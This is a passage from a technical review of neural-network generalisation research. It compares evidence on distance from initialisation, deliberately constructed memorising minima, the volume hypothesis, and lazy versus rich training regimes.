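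The shape of the curves also depended on the learning rate and optimiser. Zhang and Louis plotted distance divided by √n against the number of training examples n. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 gave a long plateau and then a collapse, whereas 0.01 gave a smooth decline. For DenseNet-121 on Fashion-MNIST, Adam gave a U-shaped curve and SGD with momentum gave a nearly straight decline on logarithmic axes. In each pair, accuracy changed in much the same way under both settings.

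These curves show distance divided by √n, so a distance that grows as n^0.4 appears as a decline of n^−0.1. A falling curve is therefore compatible with the growing distances that Nagarajan and Kolter reported. Where the U rises, the distance was growing faster than √n, so the objection about training set size can be even more serious under Adam than under SGD.

The optimiser also affects how the distance changes after interpolation. For ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, the distance kept rising under Adam after training accuracy reached 100%, but stayed almost level under SGD with momentum. Test error remained similar. Comparisons of distance under Adam therefore depend on when training stops.

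Zhang and Louis studied networks whose predictions do not change when all the trainable weights are multiplied by the same positive number. They proved that any run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay can be matched by a second run with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay. At every step, the second run's weights are a scaled-up copy of the first's, so the two networks make identical predictions. If the scale grows by 0.03% per step, it is about 20 times as large after 10,000 steps. The distance from initialisation can therefore become arbitrarily large without affecting generalisation. Raw distance cannot explain why such networks generalise, although the distance between the directions of the initial and final weights still could.

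Optimisers influence which solution training finds, so one could argue that these measures should respond to the optimiser. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the learned function changes, but they object to large changes when test error stays the same. This is a fair test of distance as a predictor, but it is stricter than claim 2 requires, because a wide benign region may contain equally good networks at many distances, provided that memorising networks are rare throughout it.

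The bound that did best in their tests does not contain distance at all. It starts from the probability p that randomly drawn weights fit the whole training set. Its main term limits the test error ε by

−log(1 − ε) < log(1/p) / (n − 1),

with small additions for the confidence level. If random weights fit 10,000 examples with probability e^−1000, the error is at most about 10%. The limit holds for a function drawn at random from those that fit, in proportion to their prior probability. To estimate p, Zhang and Louis used the Gaussian process that an infinitely wide version of the network approaches. The bound was higher for noisier labels and ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. For a fully connected network on MNIST it was 0.142, against a test error of about 0.03.

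This is close to Wilson's explanation by volume, which does not depend on where training starts. The bound cannot explain why one optimiser generalises better than another, since it ignores the path of training, and the infinitely wide approximation leaves out feature learning. But the bound tracks the difficulty of the data without measuring how far the weights move, so a short distance is not needed to explain how generalisation depends on that difficulty.

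## Memorising solutions found close to the start, from 2019

Ordinary training on correct labels almost never produces memorising solutions, which fit the training data but generalise badly, so the large comparisons could not show where these solutions lie. In 2019 two groups produced them deliberately and found that SGD can reach them without much trouble. One group also concluded that they lie close to random starting weights, but its published distances do not support this. The experiments did establish that a network can stay near its starting weights and still generalise badly if it starts in the wrong place.

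### A loss that rewards mistakes

Huang and colleagues tested their own suggestion that bad minima are rare and far from the starting region by looking for some. They trained on a "poisoned" loss, which rewards a network for fitting the training set and also for getting other examples wrong:

L(w) = (1 − β) · average over the training set of [−log p] + β · average over the poison set of [−log(1 − p)].

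Here p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The poison set contains correctly labelled examples from the same source as the training set, and β is its share of each batch. When p is 0.99, the loss is 0.01 on a training example but 4.6 on a poison example. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero. The resulting weights also minimise the ordinary training loss, but they predict badly on new examples.

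They tried this on the swiss roll, a toy problem in which two classes of points spiral around each other. They trained a network with ordinary SGD, saved its weights after every tenth epoch, and started a poisoned run from each saved point. Every poisoned run reached nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run ended with 98.5% test accuracy.

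Huang and colleagues concluded that bad minima are everywhere along the path of SGD. Their evidence that these minima are close to the path is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay together. t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the plot does not show how far apart two networks are, and they published no distances in weight space. A bad minimum close to one of the later saved points could also be far from the initial weights.

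They repeated the comparison on SVHN, whose 531,000 extra labelled images can serve as poison. Two ResNet-18 networks had the same initial weights and training settings, except for β. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but the normal network scored 97.1% on the test set and the poisoned one scored 28.2%.

These results show that bad fits to true labels exist and that gradient steps can reach them from an ordinary start. They are weaker evidence about claim 2, which concerns the fits that ordinary training can reach. In a poisoned run, the labels of the poison set indicate which answers to avoid, and ordinary training never has that information.

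### Training on random labels first

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) found a three-step way to reach bad fits without extra labelled data.

1. Make several copies of every training image, black out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, and give each copy a random label.
2. Train a network on these copies from random starting weights, using plain SGD, until it fits them all.
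3. Use the resulting weights as the start of a new run on the original images with their true labels.

The experiments covered four network designs on four data sets. In nearly every case the final run reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, just as training from a random start did. With plain SGD, however, its test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower than from a random start, with the largest drop on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Data augmentation here means random crops and flips.

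| Method used on the true labels | From a random start | From the random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay only | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation only | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum only | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Standard recipe | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The network that scored 56.0% still did far better than guessing, so it had learned something general as well as memorising. Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery in the other rows to explicit regularisation. They argue that it makes bad solutions less favourable throughout training, including long before the network fits the data, which helps SGD escape them.

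The momentum row fits that explanation less well. Momentum does not penalise complicated solutions, yet it removed almost all of the damage on its own. Liu and colleagues used the usual coefficient of 0.9, which makes steps in a consistent direction about ten times as long, so longer steps may be enough to escape. They accept that an unusually large learning rate might also let plain SGD escape, and they kept to standard schedules to exclude that effect.

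Plain SGD from the random-label start moved the weights only a short way, about 0.2 of their final norm, but the resulting network generalised badly. Staying near the start is therefore not enough for good generalisation, and claim 3 can hold only for suitable starts. These starting weights already encode a random label for every image, unlike ordinary random weights, which contain no information about the training set. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't cover such starts, because its prior has to be independent of the training data. Large random weights can also make a bad start, even without any earlier training.

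### What the published distances can establish

Liu and colleagues also measured the distance from each run's starting weights to its final weights, divided by the norm of the final weights, ‖w − w₀‖/‖w‖. These are their averages over five runs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Starting weights | End of training | Distance divided by final norm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | True labels, plain SGD | 0.953 |
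| Random | True labels, standard recipe | 3.917 |
| Random | Random labels, plain SGD | 0.873 |
| Random-label solution | True labels, plain SGD | 0.207 |
| Random-label solution | True labels, standard recipe | 12.421 |

The final weights of the bad fit (fourth row) were also 0.879 from the original random start. Plain SGD therefore seemed to move the weights about 0.9 whether it ended at a good fit, a bad fit or a fit to random labels. Liu and colleagues inferred that bad models "seem to always be in close proximity to random initializers".

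That would seriously undermine claim 2 if it were right, but dividing by the final norm hides large differences in distance, because the ratio levels off near 1 as the weights grow.

| Distance travelled, in initial norms | Ratio if the move is at right angles to w₀ | Ratio if the move is straight outwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.91 |

A ratio of about 0.9 is therefore compatible with anything from a moderate distance to a very long one. To recover the distance, we have to assume which direction the weights moved in. If they moved at right angles to w₀, a ratio ρ corresponds to a distance of ρ/√(1 − ρ²) initial norms. Under that assumption, ResNet-18 travelled about 3.1 initial norms on the true labels and 1.8 on the random ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. VGG16, another image network, travelled further on the random labels,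 with ratios of 0.907 for true labels and 0.950 for random ones corresponding to 2.2 and 3.0 initial norms. Across the four designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), the ratio was higher for random labels in 10 of the 12 combinations, the exceptions being ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

These distances are calculated under an assumption rather than measured. The other published ratios allow a check that assumes nothing about direction, because any side of a triangle lies between the difference and the sum of the other two. The check uses an initial norm of 1 and treats the averages as if they came from one run.

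1. The standard-recipe run from the random-label start ended 3.902 times its final norm s away from the original random start. That distance must lie between 1 − s and 1 + s, so s is between 0.20 and 0.34.
2. The same final weights were 12.421s away from the random-label solution. The norm of the random-label solution is therefore between 11.421s and 13.421s, or between 2.3 and 4.6.
3. The random-label solution was 0.873 times its own norm away from the random start, which makes the distance between 2.0 and 4.0.

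The right-angle estimate of 1.8 was therefore slightly too low. The same method gives ranges for the other runs.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured from the random start | Distance in initial norms |
|---|---|
| True labels, standard recipe | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| True labels, plain SGD | 0.5 to 20 |
| Random labels, plain SGD | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Bad fit to the true labels | 1.7 to 5.1 |

The standard recipe had by far the largest ratio from a random start, at 3.917, but it moved the weights less far than memorising did. Its ratio is large because the weights ended at a third of their initial norm or less, probably because of weight decay. Shrinking straight towards the origin would by itself account for a distance of 0.8. The 12.421 ratio in the first table is likewise large because the weight vector started long and ended short.

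For plain SGD on the true labels, the range is too wide to tell whether ResNet-18 moved farther than it did on random labels. The distances can be compared for a few other combinations. DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10 moved at most 4.3 times its initial norm on the true labels and at least 5.5 times on the random ones. For VGG16 on CINIC-10, the figures are at most 5.4 on the true labels and at least 6.8 on the random ones. In these two cases, the random-label solution must be farther from the start than the true-label solution.

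That agrees with the hypothesis, but the extra distance may have other causes. The random-label runs had several copies of every image to fit, so they probably took many more steps. ResNets and DenseNets also use batch normalisation, so some of their extra distance may be growth in weight scale that does not affect predictions, as in Keskar and colleagues' runs.

### The rival explanation by volume

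Huang and colleagues proposed that SGD avoids the bad minima they had found because good minima occupy far more of weight space, so almost any method of lowering the loss is likely to end in a good one. Their explanation did not use distance from initialisation, and others later named it the volume hypothesis.

Small random changes to a network's weights shift its boundaries between classes. At a flat minimum, such changes do little harm, so the boundaries must lie well clear of the training points. On the swiss roll, the good network had boundaries like this. The poisoned network put many training points on small islands or at the tips of narrow peninsulas inside the other class's region, where a slight shift of the boundary would misclassify them.

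In a space with many dimensions, small differences in width become very large differences in volume. If one basin is twice as wide as another in each of N directions, its volume is 2^N times as large. Huang and colleagues defined a basin as the weights near a minimum with a loss below 0.1. They measured its radius r in 3,000 random directions, and estimated its volume by multiplying the average of r^N by the volume of a ball of radius 1. On SVHN, the good basins were larger than the bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin only 9% wider in every direction would be larger by about that much.

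Huang and colleagues also devised a problem on which the volume account predicts failure. Points of two classes lay on rings, and a circle could separate them. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, networks found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, the circle still fitted the data perfectly, but it ran close to so many points that the solution was sharp. Networks then learned irregular boundaries that picked out individual points of one class. This suggests that training favours solutions that tolerate disturbance, even when a simpler one is available.

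They also argued that the shape of the loss surface matters more than the choice of optimiser. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which used no gradients, and all 13 generalised far better than a linear model with about as many weights as their ResNet. But the methods all start from random weights and improve them gradually, which could also explain the agreement. Telling whether volume or nearness to the start is responsible requires a method that draws every candidate network independently instead of reaching it from a starting point.

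### Guessing the weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran that experiment in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, and Wilson relies on their random-sampling result. Their "Guess & Check" method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training set, and repeats until it finds one that makes no training errors. A network found this way has no starting point in the usual sense and, like a second random initialisation, lies far from any given start. If only solutions near a start generalised, guessed networks should generalise poorly.

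Guessing takes so many attempts that the method only works on tiny problems. If a network's answers were coin flips, fitting 16 images from two classes would take 65,536 guesses on average, and every additional image would double that number. Chiang and colleagues used a LeNet with over 10,000 weights on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. A network of this size can fit its training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, but the guessed networks reached about the same test accuracy as networks trained by SGD.

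That result depends on how they made the comparison. They scaled each layer's weights to a fixed length, calculated the training loss, and compared guessed and trained networks only within the same range of loss. They acknowledged that without this grouping SGD does much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. On larger training sets, they also tried searches that improve the weights gradually without gradients, and again found similar accuracy, though they noted that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

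Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the close match between SGD and guessing to SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn these, like the guessed weights, uniformly between −1 and 1, which made them much larger than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanish and SGD stops improving. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and compared them with guessed networks. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on the test set and guessing 82.8%. With starting weights of the normal size, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guessing did not change, because rescaling the layers of this network does not affect which class it chooses.

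Peleg and Hein then used the guessed networks as starting points for SGD. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. In this setting, the networks that SGD finds are much better than a typical perfect fit, so they must occupy only a small part of the volume of all perfect fits. Making the networks wider helped SGD but had little effect on guessing. The margins of SGD's solutions also grew with width, which is another possible reason for its advantage. Peleg and Hein did not report how far SGD had moved, so nearness to the start is also a possible reason.

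### More data narrows the gap

A training set of 16 images rules out very few functions, so a typical perfect fit may generalise better with more examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested this with up to 600 training images in ten classes. Guessing weights at random until a network fits that many images is infeasible, so the paper used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

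Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, comes from statistical physics. It flips a few weights at a time and usually rejects moves to combinations of accuracy that it estimates to be common. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, until the algorithm spends about equal time on each one. The estimates then show how common each combination is. Some runs took more than three weeks. The table gives test accuracies for the basic network on MNIST. The column for a typical perfect fit gives the most common test accuracy among weight settings that make no training errors.

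| Training images | Typical perfect fit | Full-batch gradient training | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient training shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, for all three network designs and on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles the conflicting evidence. Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets, while a study using methods from molecular dynamics had used large ones and found typical fits about as good as SGD's.

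The trend is less regular than this account suggests. The advantage of SGD grew slightly from 300 to 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and data set. The trend also depends on how we measure the gap. On MNIST, the ratio of the typical fit's errors to those of full-batch training rose from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600.

In a network with binary weights, every weight vector has the same norm, so differences in norm cannot explain a larger volume of good fits. Distance from a given starting point still varies, because two settings can differ in few weights or in many, but Pakman and colleagues did not sort the fits by distance.

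A theorem points the same way as their results. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. Suppose that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could produce the correct labels. With high probability, the error of the randomly drawn network is then at most of order

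w d W D / n,

apart from logarithmic factors and constants.

The proof relies on the many ways a large network can contain the small one. The large network needs to reproduce the small one in only some of its units, so most of the remaining weights can vary freely. Each good small network therefore corresponds to a huge volume of good large ones, while a function that fits the training data by accident usually has no such advantage. For continuous weights, the small network must also keep working when its own weights change a little, or the volume would be zero. Madhow and Wang show how much change it can tolerate.

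For a large network 1,000 units wide and ten layers deep, and a small one 10 units wide and three layers deep, w d W D is 300,000. The guarantee therefore requires far fewer examples than the large network's roughly 9 million weights, but more than CIFAR-10's 50,000. It also covers data in which a share ε of the labels is wrong, with an error of order Wε. At a width of 1,000, that is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

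The theorem counts against the part of claim 2 that says memorising fits lie farther out. Almost all of the volume that Madhow and Wang sample from is far from any particular starting point, for the same reason as with Guess & Check. Given enough data and a simple enough rule, most perfect fits in that distant region generalise. Distance could then still help when data are scarce, but being far from the start would not by itself be a reason to suspect a solution of memorising.

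### Volume weighted by the initialisation

Plain volume treats all of weight space alike, however far it is from where training begins. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured instead the probability that a random initialisation lands in a given region. For a small region of volume V around weights w, with starting weights drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ,

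−log(probability) ≈ −log V + ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + a constant.

A region is therefore more probable if it is large or if it is close to the origin. With 10,000 weights and σ = 1, a typical start has norm 100. Moving a region from norm 100 to norm 102 raises the second term by 202, which makes the region about 10⁸⁸ times less probable. Making the region 2% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10⁸⁶, which nearly cancels the change. Small differences in width and in norm have effects of similar size, so we cannot tell from an estimate of the probability alone which of them produced it.

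The distance in this formula is the weight norm, because the bell curve is centred on the origin. To use distance from initialisation instead, we would centre the curve on the starting weights w₀, as Dziugaite and Roy did with their prior. The second term would then become ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). This calculation includes both explanations, since good fits could outweigh memorising ones because they take up more volume, because they lie closer to w₀, or both.

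A ball's volume also grows so quickly with its radius that, with 10,000 weights, nearly all of the volume lies close to the surface. If training confines the weights to a small ball, it excludes almost every solution, good or bad. This improves generalisation only if the excluded solutions are worse on average than those that remain. Testing this would require measuring the share of memorising fits at each distance from a fixed start, which none of these volume studies did.

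Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of regions in which a network's predictions stay almost the same as those of the trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, it was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They also trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with a poisoned loss. The poisoned network ended in the less probable region, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, its region was the more probable one. This changed after about 30,000 steps, when its test performance also began to fall behind the normal network's. They attribute this pattern to the poison first slowing learning and later causing overfitting.

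Their work also casts doubt on the earlier volume estimates. In high dimensions, the average of rᴺ depends almost entirely on the few directions in which a basin is very wide, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose calculate that simple random sampling usually gives an estimate that is too low by millions of orders of magnitude. This error is far larger than the 10,000 orders that separated good and bad basins on SVHN, though it may affect both kinds of basin similarly. They improved the estimate by sampling flat directions more often, but they do not know how accurate it now is.

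### Objections to the volume account

Volume in weight space is hard to define. Rescaling two neighbouring layers in opposite directions can leave the function unchanged while stretching the surrounding region of weight space. Moving the weights in some directions does not affect the predictions, which makes the unweighted volume infinite. Weighting by the initialisation distribution keeps the volume finite but makes it depend on the chosen distribution. Huang and colleagues themselves asked how volume should be defined in such a space.

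Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, showed that a larger basin does not always mean better generalisation. They confirmed that poisoned minima are smaller on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in most cases even when wrongly labelled examples made up only about 3% of the training set. They then trained networks on larger sets of correctly labelled images and measured all the basins using only the small training set. The networks trained on more data generalised much better, yet their basins were smaller than those of the networks trained on the small set.

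Their explanation is that each additional example rules out some weight settings, so basins shrink as the data grow. Basins that generalise poorly shrink fastest, and a solution whose basin is relatively small with 600 images can have one of the largest with 60,000. Basin volume could then explain which solution SGD finds on a given training set, including why a small training set gives poor results. The largest basin would not necessarily be a good one. In some of their runs on the swiss roll and on modular arithmetic, training found a minimum with a smaller basin than the alternatives. Many small basins of the same kind could still have a large total volume, but the hypothesis would then be harder to test by measuring single basins.

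Pakman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that whether a solution generalises depends on the examples outside the training set. Until someone specifies those examples, the statement that good solutions have more volume either repeats what needs explaining or has no definite meaning. They prefer to start from simplicity, arguing that many weight settings compute simple functions and few compute complicated ones. Simple functions therefore make up most of the solutions that fit the training data, and they generalise when the true rule is simple. The same objection applies to claim 2, since being close to the initialisation does not make a function suit the data.

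Liu and colleagues' experiment is also hard to explain by volume alone. The true labels define the same loss surface, with the same basins, whether plain SGD starts from random weights or from the random-label solution. If SGD chose among perfect fits in proportion to their volume, both starts should have led to about the same test accuracy, but the random weights led to 84.8% and the random-label solution to 56.0%. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples fairly from all good fits, is probably false for real networks. They favour a weaker form, in which random initialisation spreads runs fairly across the basins and the optimiser then settles within one. This form is compatible with the low accuracy from the random-label start, but only because it makes the outcome depend on where training begins.

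## Lazy and rich training, 2018 to 2026

Liu and colleagues started training from weights fitted to random labels and showed that the solution SGD reaches depends on where training begins. Ordinary random initialisations also differ, most simply in the size of their weights. Large starting weights make training lazy, which means that the network fits its data while its weights move only a short distance and its features barely change. Training is rich when the starting weights are small, and the features adapt to the task. In most experiments that compare the two, lazy networks predict worse on new data. A short distance from initialisation can therefore mean that the network has learned few useful features.

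### What makes training lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, worked out when a network keeps behaving like its linear approximation. Suppose its outputs start a distance r from the labels and change at a rate J per unit of movement in the weights. The weights then have to move about r/J to fit the labels. Over that distance J itself changes by about C·r/J, where C is the curvature, the rate at which J changes as the weights move. Dividing by J gives the relative change in the gradients:

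κ = rC / J².

Training is lazy when κ is far below 1. Large width is one way to make κ small, but training a small network can be lazy too.

Multiplying the network's output by c raises both J and C by a factor of c, so κ falls as 1/c. Multiplying all the starting weights of an L-layer ReLU network by α instead raises J by a factor of α^(L−1) and C by a factor of α^(L−2), so κ falls as α^(−L). Both results assume that the untrained output is zero, as in Hu and colleagues' paired networks, or at least does not grow with c or α.

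When a network with one hidden layer of h units adds up the units' contributions and divides the sum by √h, each unit contributes about 1/h to J², so J stays constant as the width h grows. C falls as 1/√h because each unit's weights interact only with one another, and κ falls with it. If the network divides by h instead, κ does not fall, and the features keep changing at any width.

The same estimates give the distance, r/J, that the weights have to travel.

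| Change to the network | Distance from initialisation | Initial norm | Distance divided by initial norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output multiplied by c | Falls as 1/c | Unchanged | Falls as 1/c |
| Starting weights of L layers multiplied by α | Falls as 1/α^(L−1) | Rises as α | Falls as 1/α^L |
| h hidden units, sum divided by √h | Roughly constant | Rises as √h | Falls as 1/√h |
| h hidden units, sum divided by h | Rises as √h | Rises as √h | Roughly constant |

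Early work on lazy training focused on width. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that the tangent kernel of a fully connected network approaches a fixed limit as all its layers widen. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) adds that this limit holds during training up to a time fixed in advance. A wide enough network with the usual random starting weights is therefore lazy without deliberate rescaling.

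This would explain why Neyshabur et al. and Nagarajan and Kolter found distances that mostly did not grow with width. But multiplying the output by a million would shorten the distance by a factor of a million, and nobody would expect that alone to improve generalisation.

### How to tell whether a run was lazy

The direct test of whether training has changed the features is to compute the tangent kernel before and after training, rescale the two matrices to the same overall scale, and compare them. The rescaling is needed because a change in overall scale alters only the speed of training. If the rescaled matrices still differ, the features have changed.

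Computing the kernel takes a lot of compute for a large network, so researchers often measure relative movement instead, which is the weights' distance from initialisation divided by their initial norm. Relative movement can be large even when training is lazy, because a linear model's kernel stays constant however far its weights move. It can also be small when training is rich, if the network contains many large weights that never move. These raise the initial norm and shrink the ratio, even if the remaining weights learn entirely new features.

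Chizat and colleagues also used a check for ReLU networks that takes less computation. A ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and they measured the share of units that were on for the same inputs before and after training. A share close to 100% is strong evidence that the linear approximation held.

### A network with four weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found a model simple enough to solve exactly at every initialisation scale. With two input features, it predicts

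f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

The coefficient of feature i is βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². All four weights start at α, so the untrained output is zero and the starting norm is 2α. Suppose the model is trained on one example, x = (1, 2) with label y = 2. Every pair of coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits it exactly.

The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to xᵢuᵢ, so each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size. With very short steps this gives

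uᵢ = α e^(s·xᵢ) and vᵢ = α e^(−s·xᵢ),

where s rises from zero until the prediction is correct. Since x₂ is twice x₁, the factor by which u₂ grows is always the square of the factor for u₁.

Starting from α = 10, u₁ and u₂ need to grow only by factors of 1.001 and 1.002 to fit the example. With so little growth, the coefficients rise in proportion to the inputs and end at (0.4, 0.8), the fit with the smallest ‖β‖. Starting from α = 0.01, u₂ has to grow about a hundredfold, while u₁ grows only tenfold. The second coefficient ends about 100 times as large as the first, so the solution is close to (0, 1), the fit with the smallest |β₁| + |β₂|.

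The last column of the table gives the mean squared error on new inputs whose features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, assuming the true rule is y = x₂.

| α | Coefficients | Distance from initialisation | Distance divided by initial norm | Error if y = x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.032 | 0.0016 | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.012 |
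| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.99 | 50 | 0.0001 |

The run that moves farthest from initialisation gives by far the best predictions, and the kernel test shows why. At α = 10 the kernel changes by less than one part in 100,000, so the two features keep equal weight. At α = 0.01 the final kernel weights the second feature about 100 times as heavily as the first, so the model has in effect learned which input matters.

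Rich training helps here because the true rule is sparse, meaning it uses few of the available features. If y were 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ instead, the lazy solution would be exact and the solution near (0, 1) would have an error of about 0.2.

With more features, the gap becomes much larger. Woodworth and colleagues considered rules that use r out of d features. The number of examples needed to generalise well grows as r log d from a very small initialisation and as d from a large one. For 5 useful features out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors. With fewer than 1,000 examples, training fits the training data perfectly from either initialisation.

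Width can have the same effect as a large starting scale, even if the untrained output is small. Woodworth and colleagues studied a model that multiplies two matrices with an inner dimension, or width, of k. If k is 10,000 and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, each entry of the product is a sum of 10,000 terms of random sign, which mostly cancel and leave a value of about 1 in size. The sums of squared weights that govern training do not cancel, and they come to about 100. In experiments on a simply structured matrix with missing entries, training recovered those entries from few known ones only when these sums were small.

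### What distance decides in this example

The table compares different starting weights, whereas the distance hypothesis is about different fits near the same starting weights. For α = 10, we can list the fits to the same example by their distance from the starting weights.

| Fit | Distance from the α = 10 start | Error if y = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.032 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.035 | 0 |
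| (2, 0) | 0.071 | 5 |
| (10, −4) | 0.38 | 125 |

In this case, staying close to the initialisation excludes the worst fits, as claim 2 predicts. But it does not select the best one, which is 12% farther from the initialisation than the fit training reaches. Which of the remaining fits training reaches depends on the initialisation scale.

In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the nearest fit. Woodworth and colleagues showed that in their model this holds only in the limits of very large and very small α. From α = 0.1, the nearest fit is (0.028, 0.986), at a distance of 0.900, but gradient descent ends at (0.097, 0.952), at a distance of 0.908. The distances differ by less than 1%, yet the nearest fit has less than a tenth of the error of the fit that gradient descent finds. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's guarantee of a nearly shortest path therefore does not rule out large differences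 in generalisation.

In this model, the overall scale of the starting weights matters, and in lazy training their proportions also affect the final predictions. If the first feature's weights start three times as large as the second's, the solution for very large α moves from (0.4, 0.8) to (1.38, 0.31). In the limit of very small α, where training is fully rich, the solution stays at (0, 1).

### The cost of starting small

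Very small starting weights make training slow, because the gradients vanish when every weight is zero. In the model with squared weights, the initialisation scale α may also have to be exponentially small before the solution comes close to the sparse limit. With cubes or higher powers, which correspond to deeper networks, α can be considerably larger. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest scale that still generalises. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the standard initialisations were on the edge of the lazy regime.

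*The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) describes another complication. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from very small weights, accuracy rose quickly, fell sharply and recovered only much later. Training and test accuracy followed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. During the first rise, the outputs were still tiny and the loss had hardly changed, but the correct class already had the highest output for many images. The weights then grew larger along a few directions than along the rest, which disrupted this ordering until the other directions caught up.

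For one artificial task, they proved an extreme version in which training accuracy approaches 100%, collapses to 0 and then returns to 100% for good. Accuracy therefore need not change steadily as the weights move away from a small initialisation. Comparing networks at different distances could give opposite answers depending on when training stopped.

### Lazy networks on images

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of real networks. They first used artificial data labelled by a network with three hidden units. In a two-dimensional version, networks with small and large starting weights both reached almost zero training loss. Units with small starting weights turned towards the directions of the three units that produced the labels, while those with large starting weights barely moved and did not line up with them. With 100 input dimensions and 1,000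 examples, test loss rose with the initialisation scale until it levelled off at the loss of the linear approximation.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 made networks lazy by multiplying their output by up to ten million. The networks were VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, and a ResNet, both widened to seven or eight times the usual number of channels.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
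| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks failed to fit the training set rather than memorising it, and their training and test accuracies were nearly equal. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to tangent kernels with very small eigenvalues, which make parts of the labels extremely slow to fit. The features of these lazy networks were also poor, since some older methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84% on the same data, and a linearised network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4%. The experiment shows that lazy training cannot account for the accuracy of the standard networks. It provides little evidence about claim 2, because that claim compares networks that all fit their training data.

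### Memorisation from large starting weights

Large starting weights can also make a network memorise correctly labelled data. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using SGD without weight decay or dropout. They varied only the standard deviation σ of the first layer's starting weights. With a sine activation function, raising σ reduced test accuracy to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect.

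The cause is a loss of similarity between inputs. In an untrained network of this kind, the similarity of two inputs' hidden features is at most proportional to

exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖² / 2).

For inputs a distance 1 apart, this factor is 0.61 at σ = 1 and about 0.000004 at σ = 5. With a large σ, even two photographs of frogs have unrelated features, so a gradient step that corrects the network's prediction for one barely changes its prediction for the other. The network then has to fit each example separately and learns nothing that carries over to new photographs.

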